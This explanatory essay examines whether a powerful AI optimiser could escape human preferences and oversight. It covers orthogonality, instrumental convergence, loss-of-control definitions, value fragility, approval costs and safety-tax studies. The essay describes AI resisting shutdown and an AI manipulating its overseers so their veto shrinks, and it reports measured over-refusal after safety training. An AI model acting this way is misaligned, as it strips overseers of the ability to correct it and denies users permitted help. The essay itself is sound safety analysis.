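# Can a powerful optimiser be free of human preferences and oversight?

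## What the argument claims

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. One of its older arguments is that a machine very good at reaching goals need not respect any limit that comes from what people want, and that people may be unable to correct it or switch it off. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out part of this argument in his 2008 work on what he called basic AI drives, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both meant it as a warning, as do the researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. The British philosopher Nick Land starts from some of the same ideas but welcomes the conclusion.

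### Optimisers and power

An optimiser is a system that searches among possible actions or plans for those that score highest on some objective. For example, a route planner whose objective is a short travel time compares routes through the road network and returns the quickest. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) require that the search happen inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it.

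A route planner is finished once it has displayed a route, whereas an AI agent acts on the world and changes its plan when something, sometimes a person, gets in the way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) illustrates agency with a traveller to New York who buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. An AI agent, a program that can browse and pay as well as write, could handle the booking. It could find a flight, buy the ticket, detect that the airline had moved the departure, and rebook.

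The objective is the standard used to score the optimiser's choices. A programmer wrote the route planner's objective. A system that learns may form its objective during training, and that objective can differ from the one its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine developers training a system to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores in all of these mazes. The system's behaviour would show which objective it had learned only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

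In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calls a system goal-directed if maximising some objective describes its behaviour well, whether or not it searches internally for ways to do so. This test suits systems whose workings nobody can read, but it can identify the wrong objective. For example, a system that seemed to seek doors in familiar mazes may have been seeking the colour red all along.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) formally defines the strength of an optimiser. The definition uses the possible states of the world, the probability of each before the optimiser acts, and a function g that scores each state. A number k, zero or greater, represents optimising power. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the expected score (the average of g, weighted by probability) never falls, so if j < k, then E_j[g] ≤ E_k[g]. As k grows without limit, the expected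 score approaches the highest value of g in any state. The function g could measure travel time, paperclips or human happiness, so human approval is part of the definition only if someone writes it into g.

A chess engine is formidable by this measure, but it can only choose chess moves. The power that worries people is broader. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives a person more of this ability, for example, and a physically restrained person has little of it. Carlsmith's list of relevant settings includes scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A powerful optimiser searches well in enough of these settings to change the world at large.

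### Two kinds of freedom

A preference constraint is a limit on an optimiser that comes from what people want. Designers can build it into the objective, for example by making a route planner score scenic roads higher because the driver likes them. They can also limit the actions directly, for example by barring the planner from toll roads. Oversight is people's working ability to see what a system does, correct it and stop it. A single use of that ability is an override. A system can be subject to preference constraints without oversight, or to oversight without preference constraints.

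| | People can correct and stop the system | People cannot correct or stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| What people want limits the system | A route planner that avoids tolls because the driver asked | A system that looks after people well and lets nobody change how |
| What people want does not limit the system | A chess engine that crushes a beginner, on a laptop its owner can close | A powerful optimiser with both freedoms |

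MIRI's *The Problem* uses the example of Stockfish, the top chess program, which will not ease off out of fairness or mercy whatever its opponent does. People chose the program's objective, and that objective does not change when they would prefer a gentler game, but the owner can still shut the program down.

Clark argues that a system could realistically serve people well while escaping their correction, though this possibility is less familiar. A goal that truly requires human welfare rules out destroying humanity, because the goal fails without people. It need not rule out managing the few who can override the system, such as operators, laboratories and regulators. Clark treats their effective veto as their capacity to intervene multiplied by their propensity to do so. The veto can therefore shrink towards zero while the override still works perfectly, provided those in charge never decide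 to use it. Clark allows an exception for theories of welfare on which having a real say in how one is governed is part of living well. On those theories, a system that manipulates its overseers harms the whole population it is supposed to serve.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers the same four combinations in the document that sets out the values it intends Claude to have. If a model has good values, Anthropic expects to lose very little by also having it accept oversight. If its values are bad, oversight lets people avert disaster. A model with good values and no oversight may turn out well, but its makers would have been lucky, and a model with neither could be catastrophic. Anthropic concludes that deference to people sacrifices little and protects against a lot. This is a developer's judgement about its own product, and it depends on the expectation that deference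 will rarely be disastrous itself.

Freedom from human preferences and freedom from oversight both come in degrees. Anthropic describes oversight as a dial that runs from full corrigibility, where a system always submits to correction, to full autonomy, where it acts on its own judgement even against its overseers. Anthropic considers both ends dangerous, and full corrigibility is dangerous because everything then depends on the people giving the corrections.

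### The five premises

The case for expecting a powerful optimiser with both freedoms rests on five premises.

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a machine could put all of that into counting the grains of sand on one island.
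2. Constraints cost performance. A rule that forbids some plans may leave the best plan untouched or may remove it, but it cannot add a better one. Waiting for a person's approval takes time as well.
3. Competition favours whoever does not pay. Companies, armies or AI systems that skip the cost gain ground on those that bear it.
4. A goal-directed system gains from weaker oversight. Being stopped or redirected usually means a lower score on the objective the system already has, and this is true for a wide range of objectives (an instance of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence). Omohundro's example, which Clark quotes, is a chess-playing robot that "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions.
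5. Overseers cannot guarantee control of a more capable system. People cannot list in advance the strategies of something that plans better than they do. MIRI gives this as the reason why hardly any goal is safe to hand to a strong enough optimiser.

The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes passive from active loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the same distinction. In the passive case, people hand over important decisions, under competitive pressure or out of trust, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check. This results from cost and competition (premises 2 and 3) and doesn't require any machine to resist. In the active case, the system's own behaviour circumvents or opposes its overseers, which premises 4 and 5 give reason to fear. The argument about passive loss would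 therefore still stand even if no AI ever resisted shutdown.

Two of the premises are also narrower than they sound. Clark limits the claim about oversight to a "settled" system, one that places no value on its overseers' ability to catch mistakes, either in its goal or in how it carries the goal out. A system that expects to make errors, and expects people to catch some of them, can score higher with oversight than without. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how common settled systems are. The absence of a guarantee, in premise 5, is much weaker than a prediction of failure, because a safeguard can work for decades without any proof that it must.

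### Four conclusions

People draw at least four conclusions from these premises, each needing quite different support: that a powerful optimiser free of both human preferences and oversight is possible, that it is likely, that it would win, and that it ought to exist.

The claim that such an optimiser is possible needs only the first premise. If intelligence does not determine a system's goals, a highly capable system with no regard for human wishes could exist, and its builders could neglect to oversee it. In a footnote, Bostrom distinguishes what is logically possible from what is practically easy. He adds that giving a superintelligence any particular goal, whether or not it respects human wishes, might be hard even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

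Showing that such an optimiser is likely takes much more than showing that it is possible. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people regularly move from the modest claim about possibility to a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. This criticism is fair against anyone who offers orthogonality alone as grounds for alarm. An argument for likelihood must add either the pressure of cost and competition or the system's gain from escaping overseers who cannot be sure of containing it. The second option also requires a claim missing from the five premises, that developers will fail to give the system the objective they intended. MIRI argues for that claim at length, on the grounds that developers grow modern AI systems through training and do not design their inner workings.

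Carlsmith makes the missing step explicit in one of his argument's six premises, which says that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. He assigned a probability to each premise, given the ones before it, and in 2021 put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent. A year later he put it at more than 10 percent. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at upward of 90 percent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The two estimates carry different conditions, but a disagreement over what is merely possible could not produce a gap that large.

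The claim that such a system would win against its rivals rests on premises 2 and 3. The constraint has to put a system at a disadvantage that matters in the contest, and the contest has to reward systems that avoid that disadvantage. A constrained system that people trust with their money and data might do better than an unconstrained one they avoid. The claim is also in some tension with the first premise. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, grants that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips could exist, but argues that it would lose to systems whose goals favour intelligence itself and keeping options open. If that is right, competition narrows the range of goals that survive, even though intelligence by itself does not. The essay does not claim that the winners would be good for humans.

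The five premises describe what could happen or what would prevail, so even together they do not show that such a system ought to exist. That conclusion needs a further judgement about what is good. Land makes one in a passage quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, where he holds that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". He means that aims such as self-preservation and gathering resources, which most people regard as means, are the only real ends. Pollack replies that Land cannot know this, and that if nature contains no higher purpose, people are free to choose their own goals. Pollack would choose human ones. His reply seems right as far as it goes, because a world without given purposes provides no reason to prefer the machine's. Rejecting Land's conclusion does not commit anyone to permanent human rule. Carlsmith says explicitly that he does not assume it is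 always good for humans to keep power, and that his concern is with systems that take it from them.

### The control question

The control question is whether people can build a highly capable system and keep effective oversight of it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two official definitions of losing control, which differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* definition requires that systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. If a company could not stop its model for an afternoon but then managed to, that would be a loss of control only under the first definition.

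Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom explain what control is. They say people are in control when they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a good harvest can still fail at this and go hungry if he cannot cook. On this view, people can lose control of what they care about through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. The control question is narrower, since it concerns oversight of the system itself, but their claim that control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening applies to it directly. An overseer who has a working off switch but cannot tell when to use it lacks the sensing part of that loop.

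Chin and colleagues also point out that control always belongs to someone. A laboratory could keep full oversight of a system while everyone else it affected had none.

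## Whether intelligence leaves goals open

Bostrom illustrates the orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence along one axis and final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, along the other. Almost every point stands for a possible agent. Human minds form a small cluster, and an artificial agent could lie far outside it. Bostrom counts even the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill as close neighbours because their brains were built in nearly the same way, although they look like opposites to us.

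### The search and the score

The simplest argument for the thesis comes from how an optimiser works. If a programmer makes a route planner count tolls where it used to count minutes, the same search finds the cheapest route, and finds it just as well. The textbook model of a rational agent also separates the search from the score. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

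EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is the score that the agent's goal assigns to that outcome. Becoming more intelligent, in Bostrom's sense of better prediction and planning, means estimating P more accurately and searching through more actions, neither of which changes U. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* calls the thesis trivially true for an AI with this design, because its builders could replace U with any other utility function.

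Neural networks and people have no separate component for a utility function, so Armstrong needs other arguments for them. One starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives, about as well as any agent could. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations. But suppose something like it had a goal G and tried to design a machine that could run in the real world and pursue G. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to hold that this designer must fail, and that a human society would also fail even if it badly wanted such a machine and had a million years and vast resources to build it.

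Armstrong's argument about oracles is probably his best, because it needs no particular theory of how minds work. An oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different decisions. If people could build one, they could connect it to a much less capable AI with goal G. The weaker AI would use the oracle to predict the consequences of each available action and choose the one that served G best, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. If superintelligence is compatible with only certain goals, then, oracles must be impossible. That is hard to believe, since any superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions.

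Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds that particular designs can limit which goals an agent can pursue. A computable relative of AIXI can pursue only functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating diamonds in the world. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that some workable design exist for each goal.

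### Possible minds and likely ones

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form says that for any goal an agent could work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because wanting the goal adds no difficulty to achieving it. He illustrates this with an alien who pays a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, and they would still remember to grow food. A machine that wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without the payment.

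Neither form of the thesis predicts what anyone will build. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so they will have to work at instilling them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the same point about training, that producing a very capable system does not guarantee it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Arguments about AIXI and oracles can't establish what training tends to produce, because they contain no evidence about training.

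Bostrom claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal down, but less so if the system learns from people. Bostrom allows that a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motivations. The way people make a machine can therefore link its goals to its intelligence, even if no link is logically necessary. Competition can also link them if it favours systems that value intelligence itself.

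*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good point about organisms, but it applies poorly to machines. A language model learns from its training text and rewards, so any values it acquires along with its intelligence would have to come from those.

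### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it supports the case for alarm. They reduce that case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise assumes general intelligence, something like a human mind but more capable in every way, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal the system already has. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the argument is invalid.

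Müller and Cannon don't think that sticking to one meaning of "intelligence" helps. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone brought up to maximise paperclips could think it over and decide to live differently. A purely instrumental intelligence, by contrast, may not be much of a threat. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any person and endanger nobody, because they consider only the game. A dangerous version would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off (a case of instrumental convergence). Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a system could have that thought but not the thought that some things are more important than winning at Go.

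Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could consider whether its goal was a good one, but it would need a standard to judge by, and its standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. Usually the answer is to keep its current goal, but Häggström allows for exceptions. A stronger machine could threaten to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the maximiser adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and could offer a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

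Häggström has the stronger case on validity. Instrumental reasoning can lead a system to look beyond the board because that helps it win at Go, but it gives the system no reason to decide that Go doesn't matter. His reply, however, assumes that the machine has a stable final goal to use as a standard, which he admits is somewhat circular. He also suspects that people lack clear final goals, which would explain why they try out different ones over a lifetime. A trained neural network might be more like a person in this respect than like a utility maximiser. Müller and Cannon's objection is stronger against such a system, although reflecting on muddled goals wouldn't necessarily lead it to ours.

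### Understanding a preference and acting on it

A fraudster can understand exactly what a victim wants and use that to take the victim's savings. The expected-utility formula shows how a machine could do the same. Information about human preferences goes into P, where it helps the system predict that people will object to a plan or try to stop it. Those reactions change the system's choice only if they affect outcomes that U already scores. The system respects a preference for its own sake only if U includes that preference. Häggström imagines a Go-playing machine that could respond "Yes, but so what" on learning that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, even while accepting that this is perfectly true.

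*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, an immensely intelligent mind would discover that pleasure is one of them and paperclips are not, and would change its goals. Even so, the essay puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at close to 50 percent. Häggström points out that intelligence would correct an agent's goals in this way only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions.

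Bostrom argues that the thesis might stand even if moral facts did motivate everyone who fully grasped them, because a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without being able to grasp those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Yudkowsky argues that defining intelligence more strictly, to exclude such minds, would not reduce the power of a machine that can build vast structures around stars.

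An objective morality would not necessarily favour human preferences either. Häggström cites Bostrom's case in which the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. A machine compelled to obey it would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

### Goals made of changing concepts

Another objection is that P and U can't be cleanly separated. According to Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, a mind's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but different minds need not all arrive at the same values. On Bostrom's graph, the axes for intelligence and goals would then be slanted relative to each other, rather than perpendicular or parallel.

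An agent has to express its goal in some set of concepts, and learning changes those concepts. A machine might have the goal of making people happy and a simple idea of what a person is, then learn enough neuroscience to make software copies of human minds. Its original goal may not determine whether a copy counts as a person, or whether a paused copy does. Sometimes new concepts only add detail to the old ones. But if they change how the old concepts relate to each other, any translation of the goal distorts something, and the old goal may not determine which distortion is best.

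Limited computing power also blurs the split between intelligence and goals. No real agent can calculate expected utility exactly in a complicated world, so its preferences at any moment are likely to be rough and partly inconsistent. More thought tends to make them more precise and consistent. Some of these revisions look like changes in the agent's values, and are hard to explain as the agent learning new facts about how to satisfy its old values.

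The objection is serious for the strong form of orthogonality, and for any forecast that assumes a machine's goal stays fixed as its intelligence grows. It is less serious for the weak form, since a paperclip maximiser could exist even if it sometimes had to revise its idea of a paperclip. It also offers little reassurance, because a goal that shifts as a machine learns could shift away from human preferences as well as towards them. Designers who got the goal right at the start would still have to worry about whether it stayed right.

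### Human concepts from human text

Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing before their developers train them to be useful assistants. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) thinks this improves the odds of human-like goals, because later training can attach motivation to concepts the model already has, such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. By contrast, natural selection could not make people care directly about their genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept.

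Carlsmith accepts that a system can have these concepts without being motivated by them, so his claim is about likelihood. He supports it with evidence from behaviour. Fairly basic training has made models behave well in many situations that their training did not cover, which is surprising if their motives are wholly alien. When models had misbehaved, up to November 2025, they had mostly done so in pursuit of recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or being helpful. Carlsmith complains that pessimists treat strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard but don't treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. (He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, which did not review the essay.)

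This is the most direct evidence against treating a trained model's goals as a random draw from all possible goals. It is less clear how much it shows about any one model, because a system that understands honesty well can also imitate it well. Carlsmith himself finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if people really understood them, and that the same would be true of more powerful systems.

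### How small an error can be

A goal could closely resemble human values and still produce terrible results if a strong enough optimiser pursued it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies this possibility mathematically. Let f(x) be the value people assign to a state of the world x, and g(x) the value the agent assigns to it. Training guarantees that g passes some test of similarity to f, and the developers then deploy the agent. The paper calls g catastrophic if, for any starting probabilities and any kind of optimiser, the expected value of f falls to its minimum as optimising power grows without limit.

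Suppose first that the world has a finite number of states, N, and that all values lie between 0 and 1. The test allows f and g to disagree on at most a fraction β of the states. If people distinguish better states from worse but regard none as perfect, a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/N, so a single wrong state is enough. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches, and the trains crash if both switches turn.

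| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but a powerful version of it would still crash the trains. Ten switches would give 1,024 settings, so the test would have to keep disagreement below about 0.1 percent.

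People are safer when they regard more states as perfect. If they regard m states as perfect, and their values are not all-or-nothing, a catastrophic g can pass only when β ≥ (m + 1)/N. The agent has to misjudge all m perfect states, since it might otherwise settle in one of them, and also overrate a terrible state. With 100 states of which nine are perfect, any test that kept disagreement below 10 percent would exclude catastrophe.

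If the world varies continuously, no test of this kind is strict enough. However small the permitted disagreement, some function g matches f almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the worst possible state. The spike covers so small a share of possible states that g still passes the test, and because its peak is the highest point of g, a strong enough optimiser ends up there.

Even an agent that cares about everything people care about can go wrong by weighing those things differently. The paper describes a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction, but might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. An error in the weights can reduce human value to a given level exactly when some outcome is that bad for people and can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another.

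These theorems show only that catastrophic goals exist, which the paper acknowledges does not make them likely. It describes the spiked function as "not particularly natural" and says that most natural goals that pass a strong test will probably suit people well. Estimating the danger would require a probability for each goal that training might produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, which might make spikes rare. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make a given function's probability arbitrarily high or low.

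The model also leaves out anything people might do after deployment. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* explains that the model represents techniques that developers apply once, with no later realignment.

Carlsmith accepts that a slightly wrong goal can lead to a worthless future if a system pursues it over the long term and as hard as possible. He doesn't think people should try to build such systems, and would prefer ones that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. These would need to behave safely only in the situations they actually meet, much as an image classifier can be reliable without matching human judgement on every conceivable picture. The orthogonality thesis allows for them too, because if almost any goal can go with high intelligence, so can the goal of doing as people ask, or of stopping when they say so. The thesis makes an optimiser free of human preferences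 possible, but it gives no reason to expect one or to think that people could not stop it.

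## What a constraint costs an optimiser

According to premise 2, respecting people's wishes makes a system worse at its job, which would give builders a reason to leave those wishes out. Part of this premise is a theorem with a very short proof. The rest depends on the system and the constraint, and researchers have measured some of these losses in performance since 2025.

### Fewer options, never a better one

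Suppose a route planner can choose among ten routes, and a driver bars it from three of them. Whichever of the other seven is quickest was also available before the ban, so the planner could already have chosen it. The best time after the ban can't beat the best time before. It gets worse only if the ban removes the quickest route (or every one of the quickest, if several tie). The same reasoning applies to any fixed objective f. If B is the set of options that remain from a larger set A, then

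max f(x) over B ≤ max f(x) over A

Suppose a system decides how many hours a day, x, to run a machine, and its score is f(x) = 20x − x². More hours mean more output, but wear on the machine grows faster than output does. The score equals 100 − (x − 10)², so the best score is 100, at 10 hours. If people limit the machine to 8 hours, the best available score falls to 96. A limit of 12 hours doesn't lower the best score, because the system can still choose 10.

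In economics, the shadow price of a limit is the gain per unit from loosening it slightly. For the 8-hour limit, this is the slope of f, 20 − 2x, at x = 8, which is 4. Raising the limit to 8.1 hours increases the best score from 96 to 96.39, a gain of roughly 4 × 0.1. The 12-hour limit has a shadow price of zero because the system would not use the extra hours.

The shadow price measures what an optimiser would gain if a constraint were loosened slightly, which can differ from what it loses to the whole constraint. At 8 hours both are 4, but at 6 hours the optimiser loses 16 points and the shadow price is 8. Near the top of a smooth curve like this one, the optimiser loses little, only 1 point with a limit of 9 hours. Losses can be much larger with other objectives. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple game in which one design for accepting shutdown can lose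 an arbitrarily large number of points.

The theorem is about the optimiser's own objective, which may not be what people care about. In the railway example, a rule against turning both switches would lower the agent's best score from 1.0 to 0.9 but raise the value to people from 0 to 0.9, because the trains would no longer crash.

### Waiting for a person

Waiting for human approval limits how fast an agent can finish a task. Suppose a task needs 100 seconds of an agent's working time, and the agent has to stop five times for approval from a person who takes 60 seconds to respond. The task takes 100 + 5 × 60 = 400 seconds. An agent ten times as fast would take 310 seconds, and even an infinitely fast one would take 300. Without the approvals, the first two agents would take 100 and 10 seconds, so the approvals make them take 4 and 31 times as long, respectively.

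An agent can work on something else while it waits for approval, but the approver's time still limits how many tasks get done. Someone who spends 300 seconds on approvals for each task can get through 12 tasks an hour, however many agents are running.

A single figure of 60 seconds combines several different burdens. The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has separate penalties for delaying the task (higher if the task is urgent), interrupting the person and taking up their time with answering. It also penalises the agent's own searches, so a question can reduce the total penalty by saving a long search. How much people mind being asked can decide which system is better. *CRAFT* (2026) compares two methods for adapting a simulated robot agent. Its score counts completed jobs, then subtracts wrong actions and a penalty for each optional question. With no penalty for questions, the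 method that asks more wins by 86 to 84. With a penalty of one point per question, it loses by 75 to 78. The two methods tie at a penalty of 0.4 points.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from real use, mostly for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds, so one 60-second approval would more than double it. But the longest stretches had reached over 45 minutes by January 2026, and a single approval would add only about 2 percent to one of those. Approving every step would take far longer, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that it would also prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

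In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests, by default, with an automatic check that blocks risky actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, among business customers who had adopted the check, its users completed about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This is the most direct measurement of how much asking for approval reduces output, but it isn't a controlled experiment, and people who chose the check may already have been more productive.

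The waiting also seems to have added little safety. Users approved 97 percent of requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, and the automatic check blocked 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. Still, the programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests make people click "OK" without thinking, though he points out that the check missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands.

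Developers can also confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. This avoids most of the waiting, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. All of these arrangements impose some burden, and the automatic check probably imposes the least, but it hands most of the decisions to another AI system.

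### What safety training has cost

A safety tax, or alignment tax, is the performance a system loses because of a safety measure. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured it for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They took s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and trained it on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. One version used short, fixed refusals, a dataset they named DirectRefusal, and the other used longer refusals with reasoning from the SafeChain dataset.

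Safety training with DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful requests that s1.1-32B answered harmfully from 60.4 percent to 0.8 percent. It also cut the model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 63.4 to 32.5. The ordinary language model from which s1.1-32B was made scored 40.8, so the safety training more than undid the benefit of learning to reason. SafeChain lowered the average score by only 7 points, but the model still answered 30.8 percent of harmful requests harmfully.

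Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) wrote inevitability into its definition of the safety tax. Later experiments tried gentler training:

- Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text unlike its own. They had the model rewrite the refusals in its own words first.
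- Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had the model produce its own refusals from scratch, by telling it that a request was harmful. They trained it with a light method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.
- Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own instead of giving it answers to copy.
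- Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also used reinforcement learning, but corrected each training step so that it would not damage reasoning.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
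| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DirectRefusal, light training | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The model's own refusals, light training | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 54.5 | 55.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning with corrected steps | 65.5 | 64.8 |

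Each score is an average over several tests, and the studies used different tests, so only the change within a row means much. Xie and colleagues confirmed the original finding on a smaller model, where the loss was even larger, and then recovered most of that loss by changing only the wording. The other three studies found changes of a few points in either direction. These results suggest that the loss was real but that much of it came from crude training.

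The small gains should be treated with some caution. The smallest model that Sun and colleagues trained improved from 45.9 to 47.4 on average, and part of that gain came from solving one more problem out of 30 in a mathematics competition. Some models also got worse. Even with light training, DirectRefusal lowered one DeepSeek model's score from 67.7 to 62.9. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a broad test of knowledge after Sun and colleagues trained it.

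Their correction is itself a small constrained optimisation. At each step, training computes a change to the parameters that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, so that their product g_s · g_r is negative, the method replaces the safety change with

g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

This is the closest change to g_s that doesn't harm reasoning, at least for a very small step. The theorem implies that safety should be worse with this correction, because the method rules out the change that would improve safety fastest. But the 7-billion-parameter model did better on both safety and reasoning with the correction than without it. Neither version can have been close to the best possible, so we can infer little about them from a theorem about the best possible score.

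Safety training can also do damage that a reasoning test doesn't measure. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, DirectRefusal appeared to improve Qwen3-8B, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused rose from 0.4 to 37.6 percent. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program would notice that loss, whatever the model scores in mathematics. These false refusals also rose in the 7-billion-parameter model in the last row of the table, from 4.7 to 47.7 percent, and extra training on harmless requests reduced them only to 22.3 percent. Training a model on its own refusals worked much better. It made Qwen3-4B far safer and raised its false refusals only from 0.8 to 2.8 percent.

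All of these experiments measure the performance lost by refusing harmful requests. An agent could lose more by respecting people's wishes throughout a long project, or by accepting correction in the middle of one, but none of the experiments tested this.

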